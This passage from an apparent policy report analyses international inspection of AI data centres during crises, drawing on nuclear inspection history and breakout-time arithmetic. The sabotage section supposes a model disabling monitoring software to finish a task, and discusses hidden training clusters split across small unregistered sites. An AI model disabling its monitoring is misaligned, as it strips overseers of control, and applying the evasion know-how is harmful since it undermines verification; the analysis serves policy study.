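| Only the declared project continues | 0.5 × 0.1 | 5% |
| Both stop | 0.5 × 0.1 | 5% |

If exactly one project survives, it is the hidden one nine times out of ten. Repeated attacks widen the gap between the two projects' chances of survival. After three rounds with the same odds and no rebuilding, the declared project has a 12.5 per cent chance of still running, compared with 73 per cent for the hidden one.

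The size of the hidden project also matters, because a large cluster is hard to conceal. If the declared site has 20,000 chips and the hidden one has 2,000, the hidden site starts with 9 per cent of the total. After one round of attacks, 10,000 declared and 1,800 hidden chips would still be running on average, which raises the hidden share to 15 per cent. Most of the surviving computing power would probably still be at the declared site, unless attacks continued or the country had many small hidden clusters.

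The expectation of sabotage could affect inspection more than the attacks themselves. Delaney says that if the American government thought Chinese attacks were very likely, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least "not (visibly)". A developer that raced in secret would move its most advanced work to a hidden site before any attack happened, and leave ordinary commercial work at the declared one.

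A careful attacker, however, would have little reason to sabotage a declared project if inspections had convinced it that the project was harmless. A hidden project would alarm it more once discovered, because of the secrecy. Declaring a site could therefore make an attack more or less likely, depending on how a rival uses the information.

### Inspection data as targeting data

The details in an inspector's file would be as useful to a saboteur as to the forces that attacked the Gulf data centres. The danger is greatest if the inspecting government is also the likely attacker. MAIM creates this situation by asking a state to open its data centres to a rival that openly reserves the right to sabotage them.

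An attacker can also use inspection records to judge whether an attack worked. Barzashka used inspectors' counts of centrifuges to assess the damage years later, but a government with access to the same counts could have used them to decide whether to attack again. Regular reports on the number of working chips at a data centre would be just as useful to an attacker. A host might therefore become less willing to admit inspectors after an attack, when their reports would show how much still worked.

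The same access can expose trade secrets. Arnold notes that monitoring a rival's progress is close to stealing what it has learnt, and he expects each side to respond with secrecy, counter-espionage and false information that understates its progress. Iraq and Iran have both accused weapons inspectors of spying.

The invented example above shows roughly when a host would refuse. Suppose inspections sometimes convince the rival that the declared project is harmless, and let q be the probability that the rival still attacks after inspections. The chance of losing the declared project is then 0.5 × q, while the chance of losing a hidden one is still 10 per cent. Declaring the project is safer only if q is below 20 per cent, which means inspections would have to reassure the rival more than four times out of five.

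A host that believed its rival wanted reassurance might accept those odds. If it thought the rival wanted a list of targets, it would refuse inspectors even if its work was entirely peaceful. The rival would then take the refusal as a sign that the host was hiding something, and would be more likely to attack any site it found. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that would formalise this secrecy, in which the United States would protect its projects, promise massive retaliation for any attack and deliberately make it hard for an adversary to judge "where and how to strike". They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without coordination. It would leave very little room for foreign inspectors.

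Nobody has tested how an AI developer's government would weigh these risks. But the calculation suggests that better detection of hidden sites would help inspectors, because hiding would offer less protection. If the rival had an 80 per cent chance of finding a hidden project, declaring the project would be safer even if the rival were 75 per cent likely to attack a declared site.

### Sabotage, accident or a misbehaving model

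When training goes wrong, the operator may not know whether an enemy, a faulty machine or the model itself is responsible. Large clusters often fail without being attacked. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, described earlier, an operator with 20,000 chips would see about five faults a day in the chips or their memory. A saboteur may also try to make the damage look routine. Stuxnet's designers meant its effects to look like reliability problems, and an analysis in Schneier (2013), *More on Stuxnet*, estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

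The Institute for Science and International Security thought the Iranians probably did not know what was breaking their centrifuges. Iran shut down many groups of the machines for months, which probably limited further damage but also took working equipment out of use. An AI developer that shut down equipment because it suspected sabotage would lose time even if there had been none.

A newer possibility is that the model itself misbehaved. A model might disable monitoring software because that helps it complete a task, and the logs could look much as they would after an intrusion. The operator could save the logs and compare fingerprints of the weights, code and training data with earlier records, then rerun the same stage on separate machines. If the problem disappeared, the more likely cause would be the original hardware or an intruder on those machines. If it came back, the operator would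 suspect the model, though someone might have altered the training data before the operator recorded its fingerprint. Large training runs rarely repeat exactly, so the result might not be conclusive.

Each wrong guess has a different cost:

| What happened | What the operator believes | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Accident | The operator repairs the damage and restarts while the intruder still has access |
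| Accident | Sabotage | A long shutdown, expelled inspectors or retaliation against an innocent country |
| Model misbehaviour | Sabotage | The operator looks for an intruder and keeps using a dangerous model |
| Sabotage | Model misbehaviour | The operator abandons a sound model and months of work |

The third mistake is probably the worst for safety, because the fault would be in the weights and so in every copy of the model. The second is the most likely to start a war.

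A crisis makes investigators more likely to mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose that 2 per cent of unexplained failures in peacetime are sabotage, and that a suspicious trace appears in the logs after 80 per cent of sabotage and 5 per cent of other failures. Investigators who find that trace should put the probability of sabotage at about 25 per cent. If they believe that a crisis has raised the share of sabotage from 2 to 20 per cent, they should put it at 80 per cent. Their reasoning would be correct, but if they had overestimated the threat, they would be too confident that the failure was sabotage.

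The opposite mistake, missing a real attack, can be dangerous too. Rendall and his co-authors warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win, each with good reason given what it knew.

A false claim of sabotage could also do damage. Delaney suggests that China might insert malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and that the Americans might then be unable to trust the model for sensitive work. Proving that nobody has tampered with a model is much harder than finding a known fault, so even a false claim could cause a long delay with almost no effort from China.

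Operators would also have reasons to misreport incidents. A developer whose model had escaped its controls might prefer to tell its regulator that it had suffered a foreign attack. MAIM would give developers more reason to lie, because its supporters regard the risk of losing control of a system as a reason for other states to sabotage it. An honest report of serious misbehaviour could therefore make the site a target. Inspectors would need their own copy of the logs to check the developer's account, but after a suspected attack they might be among the first people the developer locked out.

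## What happened to weapons inspectors when crises came

Governments have shut out weapons inspectors several times since the 1990s, and in some cases investigators later learned what had happened while the inspectors were shut out. Four cases are relevant to AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, worked in Iraq, North Korea and Iran. American and Russian inspectors checked each other's long-range nuclear weapons under New START, the last treaty limiting those weapons.

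| Case | What inspectors monitored | What broke the monitoring | Length of the gap | What outsiders learned later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes | Withdrawal before air strikes, then Iraq's refusal | December 1998 to November 2002 | Iraq had no weapons stockpiles |
| North Korea | Plutonium plants at Yongbyon | Expulsions in 2002 and 2009 | Four and a half years, then more than 17 so far | It built and tested nuclear weapons |
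| Iran | Enriched uranium and 22 declared facilities | Air strikes, a suspension law and a second war | About 18 months so far at the bombed sites | Very little yet |
| New START | Deployed missiles, bombers and warheads | The pandemic, then Russia's refusal and suspension | March 2020 until expiry in February 2026 | Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit |

These cases are all failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often inspections survive a crisis. Some inspections do survive. IAEA staff have worked at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022, with Russian troops in control and fighting nearby. An international mission removed Syria's declared chemical weapons in 2013 and 2014, during a civil war. In both places, whoever controlled the site let the inspectors in.

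### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the rest. Inspectors had very wide rights of access and left cameras and sensors in factories and laboratories. Even so, Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

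Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM at the end of October 1998. UNSCOM's staff left Baghdad on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and Iraq refused to let them return. From 2000 the IAEA could visit once a year to check a store of declared uranium, but it could not learn from these visits whether Iraq was doing secret nuclear work.

UNSCOM ended without accounting for all of Iraq's weapons. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Iraq had also destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, so nobody could tell whether missing bombs had been hidden or just badly recorded. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

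Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. By its own count, UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months, and it found no stockpiles. The IAEA's head told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his staff had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors left on 18 March and the invasion began two days later. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Troops did find several thousand chemical munitions made before 1991.

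The inspectors' findings in early 2003 were broadly right, but they did not persuade governments that had gone four years without inspections. The second withdrawal also led to the loss of almost 200 tonnes of HMX, an explosive that can help to set off a nuclear weapon, which inspectors had sealed at a site called Al Qaqaa. In October 2004 Iraq's new authorities told the IAEA that the HMX was gone and blamed looters. In a collapsing state, neither the inspectors nor the owner may know who has the material.

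### North Korea after 2002

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea stopped running its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored them with seals, cameras and resident inspectors. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. That December, North Korea cut the seals, covered or disabled the cameras and expelled the last inspectors.

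When North Korea expelled the inspectors, it already had about 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage, containing enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs. In 2003 it said that it had finished extracting the plutonium, and it tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, less than four years after the expulsion. The inspectors had known almost exactly what was in the storage pond, but that knowledge did not prevent North Korea from using the material after they left.

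IAEA staff returned in July 2007 to monitor a new shutdown. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, and carried out its second nuclear test the following month. In November 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges. His hosts said they had started building it in April 2009. The hall was inside a fuel plant at Yongbyon that inspectors had known for years, and satellites had a clear view of the plant's roof throughout construction.

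### Iran since June 2025

Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA was inspecting Iranian sites almost daily. Rauf (2025), who once ran the agency's verification policy, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that this work took more than 1,000 person-days a year. But the agency's record was already incomplete. Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, later told its board that confidence in its continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time", according to Crisis Group.

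On 12 June 2025 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate inspection. Israel attacked the next day, so the inspection never took place. A year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The inspectors moved to a UN compound in Tehran, and by the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw them all from Iran for safety reasons. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran maintained that the law only gave its Supreme National Security Council the right to decide each request separately.

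The greatest concern was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons use about 90 per cent. Enriched further, the stock would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's standard, and the agency and Western powers believed most of it had survived, ThePrint reported in February 2026. It would fit into as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long.

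Inspectors returned to the undamaged sites fairly quickly. They were back at the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August 2025, and on 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed procedures in Cairo for all declared sites. Then UN sanctions on Iran came back into force. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded fuller reporting, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, but none of the attacked ones, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly visiting the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored much of the uranium, but not what they were carrying.

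The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, the day after that report, and verification stopped once more. In June, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site, under IAEA supervision, as part of a final agreement. Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over. The agency's November report, which the Iranian outlet Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, says inspectors visited Bushehr in September and October, but Iran refused every other request.

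Inspectors may have kept access to Bushehr because Russia supplies the plant. Rauf says Russia had insisted on the 2025 inspections there to meet the terms of its nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran. A foreign supplier that a government still needs can apparently preserve inspectors' access after treaty obligations have failed to do so.

According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Grossi wrote in November that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material. The agency did not know whether material had been diverted, and the same report contains no finding that Iran is building a bomb. Grossi suggested that inspectors return gradually. Iran, Russia and China replied that full inspections would have to wait until attacks and threats ended and there were credible guarantees against new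 ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

### New START

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and they exchanged data and notices of missile movements. They could count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, but they had to send inspectors to see how many warheads a missile carried.

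The United States and Russia paused inspections under the New START treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia barred inspectors from its sites, complaining that sanctions on visas and flights kept its own inspectors from travelling. American officials replied that Russian inspectors could still travel. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though his government promised to respect its limits on nuclear weapons. The United States responded by withholding its own data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after nearly six years without an inspection.

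Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads in September 2022, one below the limit. The State Department later reported that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during part of 2024, but the department was confident that there had been no large breach. Satellites and other intelligence could therefore still rule out a large violation after the inspections stopped, but could not determine whether there had been a small one.

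### Rebuilding a broken record

Continuity of knowledge saves inspectors an enormous amount of measuring. If they have weighed and sampled a cylinder of uranium and put a seal on it, on the next visit they need only check that the seal is intact. Once nobody has watched the cylinder for a year, they have to find it and measure it again, and do the same for everything else on the list. They then compare the result with the books:

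unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − stock found

In Iran's case, the opening figure is fairly reliable. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms and estimated the rest from operating records. Rauf notes that the agency also has an accurate count of the tagged cylinders from just before the strikes. The removals are harder to establish because bombs may have scattered or contaminated some of the uranium, and inspectors would have to search among rubble, unexploded weapons and toxic uranium compounds.

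Suppose inspectors eventually find 400 kilograms and Iran says the bombs destroyed the other 40.9. At 60 per cent enrichment, the missing part would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, just under the 25 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its yardstick for one bomb. An honest accounting error of less than a tenth of the stockpile would therefore be about as large as the theft that inspectors are trying to rule out.

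Delay makes it harder to account for nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 it had not checked Iran's stock for 17 months. Iran could have enriched more uranium in that time and added it to the stock. The agency cannot estimate how much, because it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has made since 2021.

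Iraq had the same trouble accounting for its bombs, and its figures did not add up even when it told the truth. Full cooperation may not be enough to clear a government that has lost or destroyed its records.

### Accusations of spying

Some accusations against inspectors have been true. Iraq complained for years that UNSCOM was spying for the United States. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' presence to listen to Iraqi military communications, partly without UNSCOM's knowledge. In 1993 North Korea objected that the IAEA was relying on American satellite pictures to justify its request to see two suspected waste sites. The pictures were genuine and the request was reasonable, but the agency did depend on a government that North Korea regarded as its main enemy.

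Iran's complaint is partly about timing. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the first Israeli strikes, and Tehran claims that an IAEA report helped prompt them, according to RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*. Even if it did, the report could still be correct. In November 2026 the US State Department offered 20 million dollars for information on Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the offer might tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi, the IAEA's director general, promised efforts to protect confidential information.

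His promise could not fully answer Iran's concern, because the United States sits on the IAEA's board and receives its reports. Iran argued in a note, published in Persian in Young Journalists Club's *نمایندگی دائم ایران نزد سازمان ملل متحد در وین تأکید کرد*, that there was no firm guarantee that the information would not be used in further attacks. Putin made a similar point when he suspended New START, two months after Ukrainian drones struck Russian bomber bases. He accused the West of helping with those attacks while asking to inspect the same kind of site.

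A government with something to hide would also say all this. But the inspectors' honesty does not settle the matter, because the host is worried about who reads their files.

### What war does to a treaty

Inspectors usually keep the right to inspect after they lose access. The main legal rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which Iran and the United States signed but did not ratify. The convention covers treaties between states rather than agreements with bodies such as the IAEA, but lawyers treat many of its rules as customary law.

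A state can leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which commits most of the world's countries not to acquire nuclear weapons, allows a member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing and needed to give only one more day's notice. The other members have never agreed on whether that was valid. Iran has not withdrawn, so it must still declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors.

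Article 60 lets one party to a two-party treaty suspend or end it if the other commits a material breach, such as violating an essential provision. When many states are parties, the others generally have to act together, though a state that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Article 60 is of little use to Iran because its inspection agreement is with the IAEA, which did not attack it, and Israel is not a party to the NPT.

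Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances, which must be unforeseen, remove an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transform what they still have to do. The International Court of Justice applied this strictly in 1997, when it rejected Hungary's attempt to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. Article 61 also lets a state suspend a treaty while the loss of something indispensable makes performance temporarily impossible. Iran's ambassador told the IAEA's board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). That may be true of a collapsed tunnel, but it hardly explains why Iran has not sent a written report on its uranium, or why inspectors can't visit an undamaged laboratory in Tehran.

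The Vienna Convention deliberately leaves open what a war does to treaties. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed this question in its 2011 articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties. Under Article 3, a conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. If the treaty's text does not settle the matter, the answer depends on its subject and purpose, the number of parties, and the scale and length of the fighting. The articles also list types of treaty that are likely to continue. The list includes human rights treaties and those that set up international organisations, but not arms control treaties. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles without making them binding.

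Iran argues that its agreement has no provisions for wartime, and its atomic energy spokesman has called for a revision, as The Media Line's *Iran Says IAEA Safeguards Not Built for Wartime* reported. Under Article 3, the lack of such provisions does not release Iran from the agreement. Article 14 would help Iran more, since it lets a state acting in self-defence suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with that defence. Iran could plausibly use this to delay visits to a site under attack. Its case is weaker when based only on threats, such as Trump's promise on 7 June 2026 to destroy the nuclear material, which Iran (2026) cited the next day in a paper to other governments. Article 15 denies any such benefit to an aggressor, but in most wars each side calls the other the aggressor.

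The IAEA replies that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. Grossi told Tehran in February 2026 that its cooperation could not depend on the removal of perceived threats. He has the better legal argument, at least for the undamaged sites, but Iran has not let his inspectors in. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. When the board did this in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to cooperate and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto Council action.

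Russia's suspension of New START ended similarly. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. Russia alleged that the United States had breached the treaty and that circumstances had changed. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and no court had jurisdiction to settle the dispute.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Data centres are the closest equivalent to enrichment plants, and large ones are easier to find than enrichment plants are. A centrifuge plant that can make a bomb's worth of uranium a year may need well under a megawatt of electricity. The hypothetical 20,000-chip cluster described earlier would draw close to 30 megawatts, and it would have to get rid of the heat. North Korea built its centrifuge hall in secret, but a government could hardly do the same with a large data centre. It could easily change the work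 inside a known site, however, as North Korea did with the building that housed the centrifuges.

Nuclear work leaves physical traces that inspectors can find years later. IAEA inspectors took samples at three Iranian sites in 2019 and 2020 and found signs of nuclear material from work that Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s. A data centre can switch its chips to a different use in minutes without moving them, and the chips keep no physical trace of the change. If somebody erased the data centre's logs, inspectors couldn't tell from swabbing a chip whether it had been running a shop's chatbot or training a military model. Electricity bills would show roughly how heavily the chips had been used, but not what they had been used for.

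Model weights resemble Iran's enriched uranium in being the small, valuable product of a large plant, but weights can be copied. If inspectors found all 440.9 kilograms of the uranium, they would know that nobody else had it, but if they found a model's weights on the right server, they still would not know how many copies existed elsewhere. The accounting equation therefore works for chips, which someone can count, but not for weights. Weights are also easier to move. Iran would need a truck to move its cylinders, and a satellite might see the truck, whereas weights can be sent over a network in minutes.

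Uranium-235 will be just as useful to a bomb-maker in a century, while a stolen or hidden AI model falls behind newer ones within a year or two. That reduces the strategic advantage of a hidden model, though one that can help somebody make a biological weapon remains dangerous however old it is. Inspectors' chip inventories also go out of date. If the world's AI computing power kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, it would be almost 120 times larger after a gap in inspections as long as Iraq's, and the chips on the old inventory would make up less than one per cent of it. Even a one-year gap could be long enough for several large training runs.

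The politics of these cases carry over to AI better than the technical details do. North Korea and Saddam Hussein's Iraq each kept inspectors out for about four years. North Korea was building a bomb, while Iraq had no stockpiles, and outsiders misjudged Iraq badly. A refusal to admit AI inspectors would be just as hard to interpret. The number of inspections could also mislead, as it might have in Iran in February 2026, when inspectors had visited almost every undamaged facility. After a crisis, AI inspectors would probably regain access first to commercial data centres that need foreign customers or parts, and last to those a defence ministry was using.

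The IAEA also had extensive oversight to lose in Iran, with a list of 22 facilities, more than two decades of inspections at the enrichment sites, and tags on the cylinders. If a war began now, AI inspectors would have no comparable record to rebuild.

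## How much AI training fits into a gap in inspection

Breakout time is how long a party needs to reach a forbidden result once it stops complying. For nuclear weapons, that result is usually enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model trained with more than an agreed number of FLOP, and anyone who knows how many chips a developer has can estimate the time with simple arithmetic. No treaty sets such a limit, so the inspection gaps below are hypothetical, though one of the clusters is real.

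### Multiplying chips by time

The total computing in a training run is:

C = n × p × u × t

Here C is the total in FLOP, n is the number of chips, p is the peak operations per second of each chip, u is the share of that peak it achieves, and t is the time in seconds. The method comes from Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues. Chips do not sustain their peak because they wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI puts u at 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs.

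Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of it. In a day, they perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

They would reach 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order, in about 29 days, and 5 × 10^26 in about 145 days. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any training run in Epoch AI's published summary.

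The table repeats the calculation for a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips and for Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The round numbers used here are based on the same chip.

| Cluster | FLOP a day | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
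| 10,000 chips | 3.5 × 10^23 | 29 days | 289 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 chips | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3 days | 29 days | 145 days |
| 1.5 million H100s | 5.2 × 10^25 | 5 hours | 2 days | 10 days |

At the largest site, two weeks without inspectors would be long enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. But a developer would rarely give one run the whole site. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* discusses a run that would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which an analyst said "would be pretty irresponsible" because the company needs them to serve customers and run experiments. In a crisis, a government might be willing to stop serving customers to free up chips for training.

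Developers seldom publish these figures, so there may already have been a larger run than Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would now be around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would take Colossus 2 about three months and the hidden cluster about 40 years. A small hidden cluster could therefore break a fixed limit while staying far behind the frontier.

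### How long a hidden project would keep training

A four-year run would normally be foolish, because a rival could start later with better chips and software and still finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the longest sensible run as:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman estimates that T would be 740 days under a strict international agreement that slowed all three. The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could do about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the shorter period and 2.6 × 10^26 in the longer one. An agreement that slows AI progress would therefore make a slow, secret run more worthwhile.

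Such a project could be split among many buildings. Rahman models a developer who divides the work among sites connected by ordinary broadband, each with the computing power of at most 16 H100s. Sites that small would not have to be registered even under the strictest proposal, MIRI's draft treaty. Within two years, 34 sites with about $31 million of hardware in total could reach 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 would take about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently in a single place with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both estimates are large extrapolations, especially the second, because the largest published run using the family of methods that Rahman models was 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

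A developer with chips but no suitable building would have to build one first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for one that draws a gigawatt is 12 months. For the 100,000-chip cluster, four months of building and 29 days of training would take about five months in total, and most of that period could be observed by satellite.

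### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so a limit set in FLOP becomes weaker every year. Researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens. The table shows how long the two smaller clusters would need to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, if they started a year from now with the methods available then.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
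|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 18 days | 181 days |
| 3 times | Low end of the estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 10 days | 96 days |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), central estimate | 5 days | 48 days |
| 60 times | MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 12 hours | 5 days |

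The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest holds the size of the model and the amount of data fixed. The highest tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute, which is closer to what a hidden project would do if it were copying something that already exists. But some models that needed little compute learnt from the outputs of stronger ones, and a hidden project may have no stronger model to learn from. A reader who replied to the MIRI essay thought 60 was too high for catching up and 3 too low. The uncertainty within a single study is almost as large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates 6, with a range of 1 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses 2 to 6.

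A small cluster probably gains less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the progress it examined came from the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's chatbots), and that the benefit of switching depends on scale. The hidden team also has to learn about new methods, which is easy while companies publish them but much harder if they become secret during a war.

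Even at a moderate rate of progress, with training efficiency tripling each year, an inspection gap as long as the one in Iraq would cut the computing needed to train a given model by a factor of about 80. The hidden cluster could then train a model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP model in under four days.

### Existing models, reinforcement learning and agents

A developer that starts from a finished model, which could be an open-weight one, needs far less computing. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new material, for example to give it a skill its makers left out. As Rahman notes, the MIRI draft treaty would ban fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training from scratch. The 10,000-chip cluster would pass that limit in about seven hours, and 100 chips would take a month.

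Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by practising tasks, can also come after the main training run. Much of the computing goes into the model's attempts, which may look like ordinary use to an outsider. A rule that counted only the main run would miss this stage, and Rahman thinks this stage is easier to spread across small sites than the main run.

A limit on training does not restrict how many copies of a model someone can run. Sevilla and colleagues' method implies about two operations per token for each adjustable number in the model, so the hypothetical model with 500 billion of them needs about 10^12 operations per token. If the hidden cluster achieved 10 per cent of its peak on this work, it would produce a million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 agents (copies of the model that carry out tasks on their own) to write 50 tokens a second each. They could spend a four-month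 gap writing software or designing better training methods without adding to the training total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that using more computing power to run a finished model can make it more capable.

### How far the answer shifts

The 29-day figure assumes that all 100,000 chips are already installed in one place, that they are all used to train one new model, and that the first attempt succeeds. The results below show the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

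| Change | Time to 10^26 FLOP, or its equivalent |
|---|---|
| Half the chips do other work | 58 days |
| A complete first attempt fails | 58 days |
| The chips are older A100s, with a peak of 0.31 × 10^15 | 93 days |
| The chips are newer GB200s, with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| The developer achieves 30 per cent of the peak | 39 days |
| The developer achieves 50 per cent of the peak | 23 days |
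| The chips are at thousands of small sites, at Rahman's 39 per cent efficiency | 74 days |
| The developer first spends four months building the site | About 150 days |
| Algorithms have become three times as efficient | 10 days |

Errors in the same direction multiply. With GB200s, 50 per cent utilisation and algorithms three times as efficient, the job would take between three and four days. With A100s, 30 per cent utilisation and half the chips busy elsewhere, it would take about eight months. An inspector who knew only the number of chips could be wrong about the training time by a factor of 70. Inspectors can fairly easily check the model of chip and the share doing other work in advance, but not how efficient a rival's algorithms are.

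### When the gap ends

The relevant gap runs from the last reliable check until inspectors have restored the baseline, which may be long after they return. Suppose inspectors leave the country that has the 100,000 chips and come back after 120 days. By then, the chips could have done at most 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the inspectors need another 90 days to find and count the chips, a secret run could pass 5 × 10^26 FLOP on day 145, 25 days after they return. By day 210, the possible total would be 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

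A baseline also has to be nearly complete. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a plan for the United States and China to pause frontier development under inspection. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman says the plan calls for declarations covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, and objects that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration. According to an Epoch AI data note reposted as *Largest AI Data Center*, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. If the undeclared 1 per cent of that compute were gathered in one place, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

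Outsiders are currently nowhere near 99 per cent. The same note estimates that Epoch's list of data centres, which aims to include the largest sites, covered 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Smuggled chips would be among the hardest to add. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of the country's AI compute, which is much more than the older estimate for 2024 alone suggested.

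An inspection gap of a given length also becomes more dangerous as an agreement gets older, unless something stops the supply of chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a rival six months behind. At the start, the rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, because both sides would have kept adding chips even though neither had improved its models. The numbers, which Gan calls illustrative, assume that computing power doubles every six months. On those numbers, inspectors who took nine months to restore the baseline would be in time in the first year but too late in the third.

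### Checking afterwards

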